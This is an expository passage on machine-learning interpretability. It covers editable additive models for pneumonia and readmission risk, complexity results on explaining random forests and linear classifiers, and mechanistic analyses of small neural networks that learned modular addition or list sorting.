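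A person can read a graph correctly without knowing why it has its shape. For example, the age curve drops for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the model learned a chance pattern from the few patients of that age. Weld suggests that doctors may treat centenarians more aggressively.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for editing such graphs on screen and used it on the pneumonia data with a physician. They removed the effect of asthma and raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger ones. On a sample of 5,000 patients, the age edit reduced accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients and misclassified two more survivors as likely to die. The physicians would accept these added errors to avoid denying care to the very old. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately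 women.

Easy editing has risks. When seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model, they disagreed about which patterns to change, and one worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues concede that the tool cannot prevent malicious edits, though it records every change for others to review.

### Why a graph can be read alone

Asthma contributes −0.30 to Ruth's score whatever her age, breathing rate or blood tests, because the model only adds its terms together. Weld proposes that a model is intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing an input will change the output. In an additive model, the user can read that change from the graphs that contain the input. When a model's parts interact, as in a neural network, the user also needs to know what the other parts are doing.

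The pairwise terms make this a little harder. For patients without cancer, predicted risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest adults. A doctor must read the age curve and every heat map that includes age to find the full effect of Ruth's age. The division between curves and heat maps is also partly a matter of choice. Caruana shows that one could move a variable's entire effect from its curve into a heat map without changing any prediction. The training procedure puts as much of the effect as possible into the curves, which are easier to read.

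A graph's contribution is also constant only on the scale of the risk score, so a doctor can't read it as a fixed number of percentage points. Deleting the asthma term raises Ruth's risk by six percentage points, from 23% to 29%. For an asthmatic whose total score is −4, the same deletion raises the risk by only 0.6 points, from 1.8% to 2.4%.

### A model with 4,456 graphs

Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. This model has 3,956 inputs, including test results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. They trained it on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823. Its AUC was 0.783, about the same as boosted trees and higher than a random forest (0.767) or logistic regression (0.752).

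The readmission model has 4,456 terms. Someone who spent one minute on each term's graph would need 74 hours to see them all, and by the end would have forgotten most of them. Yet each graph is as readable as those in the pneumonia model. In Zerilli's terms, the readmission model is intelligible but not fathomable.

Caruana and colleagues picked three patients instead of presenting the whole model, and sorted the terms by how much each one added to that patient's risk. The first patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission. The four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. The next two came from large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. For the second patient, also at 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, several of them for chemotherapy. A doctor might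 conclude that the patient's cancer was not responding to treatment, but the model contains only an association between the doses and readmission.

Such a list is accurate but incomplete. The first patient's top six contributions add up to about 1.5, but the score must rise by about 5 to go from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93%. Most of the increase therefore comes from graphs that are not on the list. Caruana and colleagues report that often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient, which a doctor with enough time could review. An auditor looking for another graph like the asthma one has to search all 4,456, because a term that matters to few patients can still endanger them.

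The search could become much longer because, as Weld warns, the number of graphs can grow with the square of the number of input variables. With 3,956 variables, 7.8 million pairs are possible, and the model stays readable only because the researchers kept a tiny fraction of them. Weld also reports that existing intelligible models perform much worse than deep networks on images, sound and text, which may have millions of inputs.

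### When input variables overlap

The first patient's four counts of hospital stays overlap, because a stay last month is included in all of them. The model still gives each count its own graph and contribution, but how it divides the total among them is partly arbitrary. If two variables always had the same value x, then 6x + 0x, 3x + 3x and 20x − 14x would all give the same prediction. A reader would conclude from 3x + 3x that the second variable raises the risk, and from 20x − 14x that it lowers it.

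Real variables rarely match perfectly, but correlated ones cause the same problem. In Lipton's flu example, correlation can make the weight on vaccination change sign when other variables enter the model. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that some of their own graphs would change if they added or removed variables and retrained the model. Each graph still accurately shows what the model computes, but the other variables in the model affect what a reader can infer from it about asthma or vaccination.

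*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) demonstrates this with artificial data generated from a known formula. The outcome depends directly on three variables, X₁, X₅ and X₆, plus random noise, but X₅ is close to the square of a fourth variable, X₃. An additive model trained on the correct three variables had a typical error of 0.528. When X₃ replaced X₅, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone choosing between these models by accuracy could easily pick the wrong one and attribute X₅'s effect to X₃.

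As a remedy, Siems and colleagues propose penalising a model during training if the contributions of different variables are correlated. Zhang and colleagues object that if two variables are identical, the penalty makes the model's use of one over the other arbitrary. In another test, they found that the penalty reduced the correlation between two curves but left them related in a way that correlation does not measure. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) proposes combining this penalty with one that discourages interactions, but does not test the combination. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several accurate models and letting them judge which variables make sense. They also urge restraint in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

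Others think the training method reduces the problem. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), a study of satellite images, used the Explainable Boosting Machine, a newer version of GA2M. It is trained by improving one curve at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so the order of the variables hardly matters. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) adds that the dependence between variables can be weak after centring and preprocessing. These points make it more likely that repeated training gives similar graphs, but they don't establish that the graphs divide the credit correctly among the variables.

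*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025), which Caruana co-wrote, comes closest to a reply from his side. It explains that the Explainable Boosting Machine is designed to split a shared effect evenly between highly correlated variables. When the researchers included an exact copy of one variable in a test with a million artificial cases, the two curves each showed half the effect. The paper therefore proposes measuring the importance of variables in groups. For each training case, the method adds up the group's contributions and ignores the sign of the total, then averages over all the cases. Contributions that cancel out then count for little, however large each one is alone. Analysts can choose the groups after training, without having to retrain the model.

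Group totals make overlapping variables easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide which variables belong together. An even split can also mislead, since in the example with X₃ and X₅ it would probably give X₃ some of the credit for an effect that belongs entirely to X₅. Splitting an effect also makes repairs harder. If the model splits the benefit of aggressive treatment between asthma and chronic lung disease, deleting the asthma graph removes only part of it, and a patient with both conditions still gets a risk score that is too low. A doctor checking the repair would have to read the two graphs together.

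## A random forest whose trees can each be read

A doctor can read one graph of the pneumonia model without the others because the model only adds its graphs together. A person can also read each tree in a random forest separately, but the forest combines its trees by voting, so a tree's vote may decide the result for one patient and make no difference for another.

To train a forest, a program draws many random samples from the training data and grows a decision tree on each. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in its sample. Because the samples differ, the trees make partly different mistakes, and their majority vote is usually more accurate than one tree.

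### Three trees that vote on heart disease

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) describes a forest small enough to check by hand. It predicts whether a patient has heart disease from four yes-or-no facts: blocked arteries, good blood circulation, chest pain and a weight over 75.

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if the patient has poor circulation and a weight over 75.
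- Tree 3 asks about circulation first. If it is good, the tree votes yes for patients with blocked arteries. If it is poor, the tree votes yes for patients with chest pain.

In all other cases the trees vote no. Omar is an invented patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes and tree 2 votes no, so the forest predicts heart disease.

Suppose Omar's doctor wants to know whether a change in weight can ever reverse the forest's prediction. Only tree 2 uses weight, which decides that tree's vote for every patient with poor circulation. Reading tree 2 alone would overstate how often weight matters, because its vote can change the majority only when the other two trees disagree. Among patients with poor circulation, they disagree only about those who have chest pain without blocked arteries. Weight therefore makes a difference in one of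 the eight possible combinations of the other three facts. Omar has blocked arteries, so no change in his weight alone could reverse his prediction.

None of the three trees contains the forest's overall rule, but working through all 16 combinations of the four facts reveals it. The forest predicts heart disease if the patient has chest pain and also has either blocked arteries or both poor circulation and a weight over 75.

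Tree 3 also has a branch that looks like a mistake. For a patient with blocked arteries and no chest pain, good circulation changes the tree's vote from no to yes. In the pneumonia model, a doctor would have to repair a graph with a mistake like that, because every graph contributes to the score. In the forest the branch is harmless, because trees 1 and 2 both vote no for such a patient. A doctor can spot a branch that looks wrong by reading one tree, but has to check the other trees to find out whether it affects the forest's prediction.

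### How the combinations grow

The three trees have three, three and four leaves, which makes 36 combinations of one leaf from each tree. Only 11 can occur, because a patient cannot, for example, reach a leaf for blocked arteries in one tree and a leaf for clear arteries in another.

A forest of k trees with m leaves each has up to mᵏ combinations of leaves. Three trees with eight leaves each have 512, ten have about a billion, and a hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and the rest can't outnumber the different cases the inputs can describe. That limit helps with four yes-or-no inputs, which describe only 16 cases, but 30 such inputs describe about a billion, and each further input doubles the number.

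### Why linearity is the wrong dividing line

Zerilli counts random forests and long rule lists as intelligible because, he says, a model stays inspectable as long as it is linear. The classification is fair, since anyone can inspect a tree or a rule, but his reason is wrong because these models aren't linear. In a linear model, changing one input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. In the heart-disease forest, weight matters for only one of the eight combinations of the other facts, and in the CORELS list, sex matters only below the age of 21. Even the pneumonia model isn't linear, because its curves bend.

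A forest adds up its trees' votes and compares the totals, but that isn't enough to make it linear, so it doesn't work as a defense of Zerilli. The last layer of a neural network also adds up the weighted outputs of the layer before it, and Zerilli regards deep networks as the clearest case of a system that isn't linear.

The rule also misplaces support vector machines, which Zerilli puts with deep networks in his most complex group. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the inputs and compares it with a threshold. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) lists support vector machines with logistic regression among its examples of linear models. Other kinds have curved boundaries and are much harder to follow. By Zerilli's own rule, a linear support vector machine with four inputs would be fathomable.

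A better test would have two steps. The first is to check whether a person can understand each part of the model in terms of the original inputs, which determines whether the model is intelligible. Trees, rules and curves pass this step, while units deep inside a network usually do not. The second is to check how much of the rest of the model a person must consult to know what a part does to the output. For an asthma graph this is at most a few heat maps, for a rule it is the rules above it, and for a tree in a forest it may be every other tree. The amount depends on what the person wants to know, and computer scientists have a way of measuring it.

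### Measuring how hard an explanation is to find

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is solvable in polynomial time, the usual standard for "easy", if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. If a program has to try every combination of yes-or-no inputs, each added input doubles the work, so 60 inputs take about a billion times as long as 30.

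For many important problems, nobody knows a method much better than that. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no one knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. A fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to compare types of model. They treated a type as more interpretable if a computer needs less work to explain its decisions, and defined three questions that an explanation might answer:

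- What is the smallest number of inputs whose change would reverse the decision? For Omar the answer is one, because the forest would predict no heart disease if he had no chest pain.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are? For Omar it is blocked arteries and chest pain. Researchers call such a set a sufficient reason.
- If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a given decision? With chest pain fixed, five of the eight combinations in the forest lead to a prediction of heart disease.

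The third answer can serve as a probability only if all combinations are equally common, which is rarely true of patients.

Barceló and colleagues analysed these questions for linear classifiers, neural networks and a type of decision diagram. These diagrams are flowcharts like decision trees, except that separate branches can merge. They also analysed the simpler task of checking whether a proposed set of facts is sufficient.

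| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Counting combinations | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means not solvable in polynomial time under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Finding a network's smallest sufficient reason is harder still because there are exponentially many sets to consider and even checking one is hard.

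The linear classifier is the easiest of the three for finding the smallest sufficient reason, but not for counting. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 5, 4, 3 and 2 points for four facts and approves a total of 8 or more. Someone with all four has 14 points. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a program adds the largest contributions first, and 5 + 4 is already enough. To find the smallest change that would reverse the approval, it removes the largest first, and after two removals only 5 points remain. Seven of the 16 combinations reach 8 points, but a program can't count them just by sorting the weights. It has to work out which sets of weights add up to enough, and no known method does this quickly for every long list of large weights. A decision tree has already divided all the cases among its leaves, so a program can add up the cases at each "yes" leaf.

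The linear classifier's disadvantage is smaller in practice than it appears in the table. Barceló and colleagues show that exact counting is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast method can approximate the count for any weights. For neural networks, counting stays hard even with such small weights, and no fast approximation exists under standard assumptions. The results still do not rank trees and linear models overall, so they fit poorly with a theory that grades models by linearity.

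The same paper proves that, for networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6. The proof relies on a further assumption that is widely held but unproven.

### Explaining one decision or the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared the difficulty of explaining one decision with that of explaining a whole model. For one decision, they considered the smallest sufficient reason, as Barceló and colleagues had. For the whole model, they considered the smallest set of input variables that determines the decision for every input. Variables outside this set never affect a decision, so an inspector could use the set to verify that a model's decisions never depend on sex.

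| Type of model | One decision | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | Hard | Easy |
| Linear classifiers | Easy | Hard |
| Neural networks | Harder still | Hard |

Explaining the whole model can be easier than explaining one decision. One decision can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons from which no fact can be dropped, and a program looking for the shortest may have to compare many of them. The whole model has exactly one sufficient set of variables from which none can be dropped, and it consists of the variables that matter in at least one case. A program can therefore test the variables one at a time, in any order, and always reach the same answer. In a decision tree each test is fast, because the program only has to compare pairs of leaves.

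The answers along a decision's path through a tree are always a sufficient reason for that decision, but some of them may be unnecessary. Finding the smallest set that is still sufficient is hard.

Linear classifiers are harder to explain as a whole because an input can have a weight and never change a decision. Suppose a lender gives 10, 8, 6 and 4 points for four facts and 1 point for a fifth, and approves anyone with at least 16. The fifth fact could matter only to someone with exactly 15 points from the other four. Those four weights are all even, so no one can have 15, and the fifth fact never changes a decision. This is easy to see with four even numbers, but with many large weights, checking whether an input matters means solving the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to an exact total and is NP-complete.

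The whole-model answer can also be less useful. Each of the heart-disease forest's four inputs matters to some patient, so its set contains all four, whereas two facts are enough for Omar. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) observe that whole-model sets often include nearly every input, and they study a looser standard in which the chosen inputs need only settle the decision with a given probability, such as 95%, averaged over the cases in a fixed dataset. They prove that under this standard, for any model that can be run quickly, including forests and neural networks, a program can find in polynomial time a whole-model set from which no input can be dropped. The corresponding task for one decision remains hard.

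The difference arises because knowing more about one person can make their prediction look less likely. Of the 16 possible patients in the heart-disease forest, five get a prediction of heart disease. Of the eight who weigh 75 or less, as Omar does, only two do. Learning Omar's weight therefore lowers the probability of his prediction from 31% to 25%, so adding a fact to his explanation does not always improve it. On average over all cases, an extra input never makes the explanation worse, so a program can safely discard inputs one by one. But this result covers only cases like those in the dataset, and an inspector worried about a rare group might need the stricter standard.

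### Fewer trees or smaller trees

In their 2025 paper on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues ask what makes a forest hard to explain. Finding the smallest change and counting combinations are both easy for one tree but hard for a forest. Both tasks remain hard even when every tree has a small fixed size, if the number of trees can grow, because the difficulty comes from combining the trees' votes.

Limiting the forest to a fixed number of trees lets a program find the smallest change, count combinations and check a sufficient reason in polynomial time by going through the combinations of leaves. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard because it is hard even for a single tree. But a program can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no fact can be dropped, although a shorter one may exist.

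A polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use here. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to a billion combinations of leaves, which a computer can check, but ten such trees have up to 10³⁰. The result is therefore useful on its own only when the forest has very few trees.

Bassan and colleagues advise people who want explanations to prefer a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This advice suits a program better than a reader, because deep trees take longer to read, and participants in experiments by Slack and colleagues made more mistakes as trees required more operations. A forest with 200 leaves could consist of 50 small trees that anyone can read, or of two trees with 100 leaves each, which have 10,000 combinations of leaves, few enough for a computer to check them all.

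Linear models lose their advantage even sooner, because combining just two of them makes all the explanation tasks in the paper hard. One model can test whether a total is at least 15 and the other whether it is at most 15. Both tests pass only if the total is exactly 15, so finding an input that passes both is again the subset-sum problem. Combining neural networks causes no such jump in difficulty, because several networks that vote are equivalent to one larger network.

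### What solvers can do with real forests

These are worst-case results. No method is fast on every possible forest, unless the standard assumptions are wrong, but forests trained on real data may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that their measure is not the definitive notion of interpretability, which most researchers define in terms of human understanding.

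Izza and Marques-Silva prove that, even for a forest, it is hard to decide whether a set of facts is a sufficient reason that contains no unnecessary facts. Their proof takes any logical formula that is true when at least one of its n conditions holds, turns each condition into a tree, and adds n − 1 trees that always vote yes. One more yes vote then makes a majority, so the forest gives the same answer as the formula. Training on patients' records would not be expected to produce such a forest, because nearly half its trees vote the same way for every patient.

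For forests trained on real data, they used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Deciding this is itself NP-complete, but after decades of work, solvers can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement, such as "if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain, tree 1 votes yes". Another statement requires the forest to give the opposite of its actual prediction.

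In Omar's case, the solver first confirms that no patient with all four of his facts can get a prediction of no heart disease. The program then lets his circulation vary, then his weight as well, and the solver still finds no patient with that prediction. When the program also lets the condition of his arteries vary, the solver finds one, with chest pain, good circulation and clear arteries, so blocked arteries must stay in the explanation. Chest pain must stay for the same reason. The program returns these two facts, which are guaranteed to be sufficient for the prediction of heart disease.

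Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on forests of 100 trees, trained on 32 public datasets with between 4 and 64 input variables. The trees were three to eight questions deep. On an ordinary laptop, explanations took less than a second on average for all but three datasets. The slower cases tended to have many possible classes. One forest with 64 inputs and ten classes took 2.8 seconds on average and up to 15 seconds. The solver was faster in 8,438 of 8,746 cases than Anchor, a popular method that gives approximate explanations without guarantees.

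The experiment covered only forests that count their trees' votes. The researchers altered the training software, scikit-learn, because its standard version averages the trees' probability estimates instead. They also left out inputs with several unordered categories, such as blood type. The solver's explanations contain no unnecessary facts but may not be the shortest, so the experiment does not show that the hardest question in Barceló and colleagues' table is easy in practice.

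A single exact explanation can also leave out something the person would want to know. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) gives the example of a decision tree that classifies a patient called Susan as susceptible to a disease. She is over 55, is overweight and has blood type A. Her age and blood type guarantee the result, and so do her age and weight. If her doctor mentions only her age and blood type, Susan may think her weight is irrelevant. If the doctor mentions only her age and weight, she may think that losing weight would change the result, when her age and blood type would still guarantee it.

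Ji and Darwiche translate a whole forest into logical circuits from which a program can list every sufficient reason for a decision and all the shortest ways to reverse it. Their method sorts the trees' votes. In a forest of three trees with two possible results, the middle vote is then the majority result. The translation takes more work than using a solver to find one explanation, and they report that solver-based methods can handle forests with more trees.

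Exact explanations avoid Rudin's objection that a simplified copy of a model may be wrong about the case it is supposed to explain. Omar's two facts guarantee his prediction in the actual forest, whatever the values of the other facts. He cannot learn from them how the trees voted, and with 100 trees neither he nor his doctor could confirm the guarantee by hand. They would have to trust the solver and the translation of the forest into logic, or ask someone else to repeat the calculation. That person would need the trees, which a company that keeps its model secret, as Equivant does with COMPAS, would not provide.

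## Small neural networks: one taken apart, others not yet

Anyone can read a tree in a random forest, but the units of a neural network come without labels, so researchers have to work out what they do from the weights and how they respond to different inputs. This research is called mechanistic interpretability, and one of its clearest successes is explaining how a small network that learned to add does so.

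Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, returning to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network is a transformer, the type behind today's chatbots, but it has only one layer. An embedding turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers, and four attention heads combine the two lists. The result passes through 512 units, which replace negative sums with zero, and a final set of weights gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. The answer with the highest score is the network's output. These dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about three days to compute a single sum.

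Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs began to rise, and it eventually reached nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A network that had only memorised the training answers could not have done this, so this one must have learned some method for researchers to find.

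### Addition as rotation

The method places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus. The whole number k is a frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a increases from 0 to p. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.

Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1. The right answer is 1, because 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 7 = 1.

1. The embedding turns 3 into three sevenths of a full turn, or 154.3°, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. It turns 5 into 257.1°, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975.
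2. The attention heads and the 512 units add the angles x and y without ever handling them directly, by means of two identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.623 and 0.782, the cosine and sine of 51.4°, which is one seventh of a turn. The extra full turn has dropped out by itself.
3. For each candidate answer c, the final weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) with a similar identity. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, and so picks out the right answer.

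The network repeats this for several frequencies and adds the scores. In the example, a second frequency gives:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

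The right answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, which a tiny error could erase. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### How the researchers tested the account

Every correct method of adding gives the same answers, so the evidence had to come from inside the network. Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the embedding. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

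They then compared the rest of the network with the formulas. For 433 of the 512 units, a short expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's about 1.4 million output scores, one for every combination of a, b and c.

A network can contain a pattern that has no effect on its answers, so a good fit doesn't prove that the network uses these quantities. To test this, the researchers changed the network and measured its loss, the error that training reduces. When they replaced the 433 units with their formulas, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts of the scores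 that the description leaves out were increasing the loss overall.

The description also helped explain the sudden jump in accuracy. By tracking the five frequencies during training, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method developed gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. The researchers could not predict when the jump would happen.

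Later researchers have treated the question as settled. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) refers to a "completely understandable algorithm", and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls modular addition "fully reverse-engineered". Nanda and colleagues used similar words, although 79 units fit the formulas less well and the analysis took much manual work.

### Networks that add in another way

A network can use the same circle to compute the same answers by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the rotation method, which the researchers named the clock. Others, whose attention heads the researchers had fixed to treat both inputs alike, used a method they named the pizza.

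In the pizza method, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example with seven numbers, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies on the line through 4 and the centre of the circle. The midpoints of the other pairs whose sum is 1 lie on the same line, though some, such as that of 2 and 6, are on the far side of the centre. The network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, much as someone might identify which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

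The score for answer c is then |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, which all equal 1 modulo 7, the clock's top score is always 1, but the pizza's is 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. The pizza method is weakest when the two inputs lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

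Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. After they reduced one of the fixed-attention networks to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75%. They also measured how similarly a small change to each input's embedding affected a score, since the effects should be the same if the network begins by averaging. The similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in an ordinary one. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, at a point that depended on the network's width.

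Most of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had arranged the numbers on circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. The others had placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. The percentages depend on the mix of settings they used, so they don't measure how common circles are in ordinary transformers. Still, the results show that one can know a network's task and general design without knowing its method.

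Whether the clock and the pizza count as two methods depends partly on the level of detail. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many different circuits can carry out one algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the networks share a single, more abstract procedure. That procedure may be enough to explain why the answers are right, but working out which pairs a network might get wrong requires distinguishing the clock from the pizza.

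### The layer in the middle

Both accounts described the input and output of the layer of 512 units, but not how the units turn one into the other. Nanda and colleagues had fitted formulas to the units' activity, and Zhong and colleagues had checked the layer by running every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that running every input gives no understanding of how the layer works internally, and that it becomes impossible when there are too many inputs.

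They solved the problem for the pizza networks. There the layer has to double an angle. The midpoint between 3 and 5 points towards 4, and twice four sevenths of a turn is eight sevenths, which is the same direction as one seventh, the right answer. Yip and colleagues found that each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one particular direction, and adds most to the score of the answer at twice that angle. The units' directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by adding thin rectangles, with one rectangle per unit. With w = 2πk/p and φ for a unit's direction, the exact area is:

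∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock's score multiplied by a constant. The formula leaves out the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is the source of the pizza's extra factor.

In the network they studied most closely, the sum over the units differed from the exact area by 3% to 5%. They also used the weights alone to calculate guaranteed upper limits on this error, which ranged from 48% to 70% depending on the frequency. These limits are loose, but any limit below 100% rules out that the description is worthless. Of 151 networks they trained, 100 had units whose input and output frequencies all matched, and the error in those was usually below 10%.

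The work also showed that the complete scores of this supposed pizza network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with the clock formula explaining 98% of the variation and the pizza formula 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most units, twice the main one, which helps where the pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such extra circles but judged that they did not contribute significantly to the final predictions. Yip and colleagues' account covers only networks with fixed attention, so it does not explain how the middle layer works in the original network of Nanda and colleagues.

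### Ten, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a stricter standard and has tried to meet it on far smaller networks. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

The task ARC has studied most is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 8, 5, the answer is the third position. The networks read one number at a time and update a few running values, one per unit, after each number. At the end, a set of weights turns these values into a score for each position.

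The smallest network has two units and ten parameters. It takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's researchers worked out what it does and then wrote a perfect version by hand. For inputs x₀ and x₁, the two units in this version finally hold max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). For 5 and 3 they hold 0 and 2, and the nonzero value in the second unit means that the second number is smaller.

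The trained version is slightly inaccurate. ARC's researchers showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the weights a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions of the plane the input falls in. In four regions, the weights differ in a direction that cannot cause mistakes. In the other two, they should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost the same. The researchers used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas an estimate from random examples would have taken tens of thousands.

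The 32-parameter network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many regions for ARC to count checking each one as an explanation. The researchers looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation stand in for several similar ones. Their two estimates of the network's accuracy, which used different numbers of symmetries, were roughly as efficient as random sampling. They also wrote an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the ten-parameter one.

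The next network the researchers attempted has 16 units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking regions was not feasible, so they looked for units that compute something recognisable and found five. After the network has read 3, 8 and 5, one unit holds roughly the largest number before the latest, which is 8. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum, which is 0.

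The other three each subtract the latest number, 5, from a maximum. The first uses the maximum of all the numbers, 8, and holds 3. The second leaves out the 8 and holds 0, and the third leaves out the 3 and holds 3. Leaving out the 8 lowers the result, so 8 must be the largest number, and the maximum of the remaining numbers is the second largest.

The researchers built a network by hand that extends this idea to all ten positions and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 units and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must use a method that needs fewer units. Most of its other 11 units connect to many others, and the researchers could not match them with units in their own version. They also could not track how the small errors in their descriptions added up, and they stopped without an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

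### Readers take up the 432-parameter network

The post prompted some readers to try for themselves. One wrote a formula for four of the units, using the largest number so far, the second largest so far and how long ago the largest had appeared. It explained about 99% of the variation in their activity. The reader conceded that the formula was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard, since it did not cover the other units or show how the weights produced the pattern.

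Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted most of the units into groups he named comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons. Disabling almost any unit badly reduced the network's accuracy, so he could ignore very few of them. He made the network easier to study by setting every input to zero except the two largest, which also raised its accuracy to 100%.

ARC responded to the readers' progress by asking for an estimate of the network's accuracy. This required deriving the patterns from the weights, whereas the comments had mostly reported patterns observed while the network ran. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step. Once those are known, the rest of the calculation is linear, with a separate formula for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions that the two largest of the ten numbers can occupy. He wasn't sure that this was what ARC had asked for.

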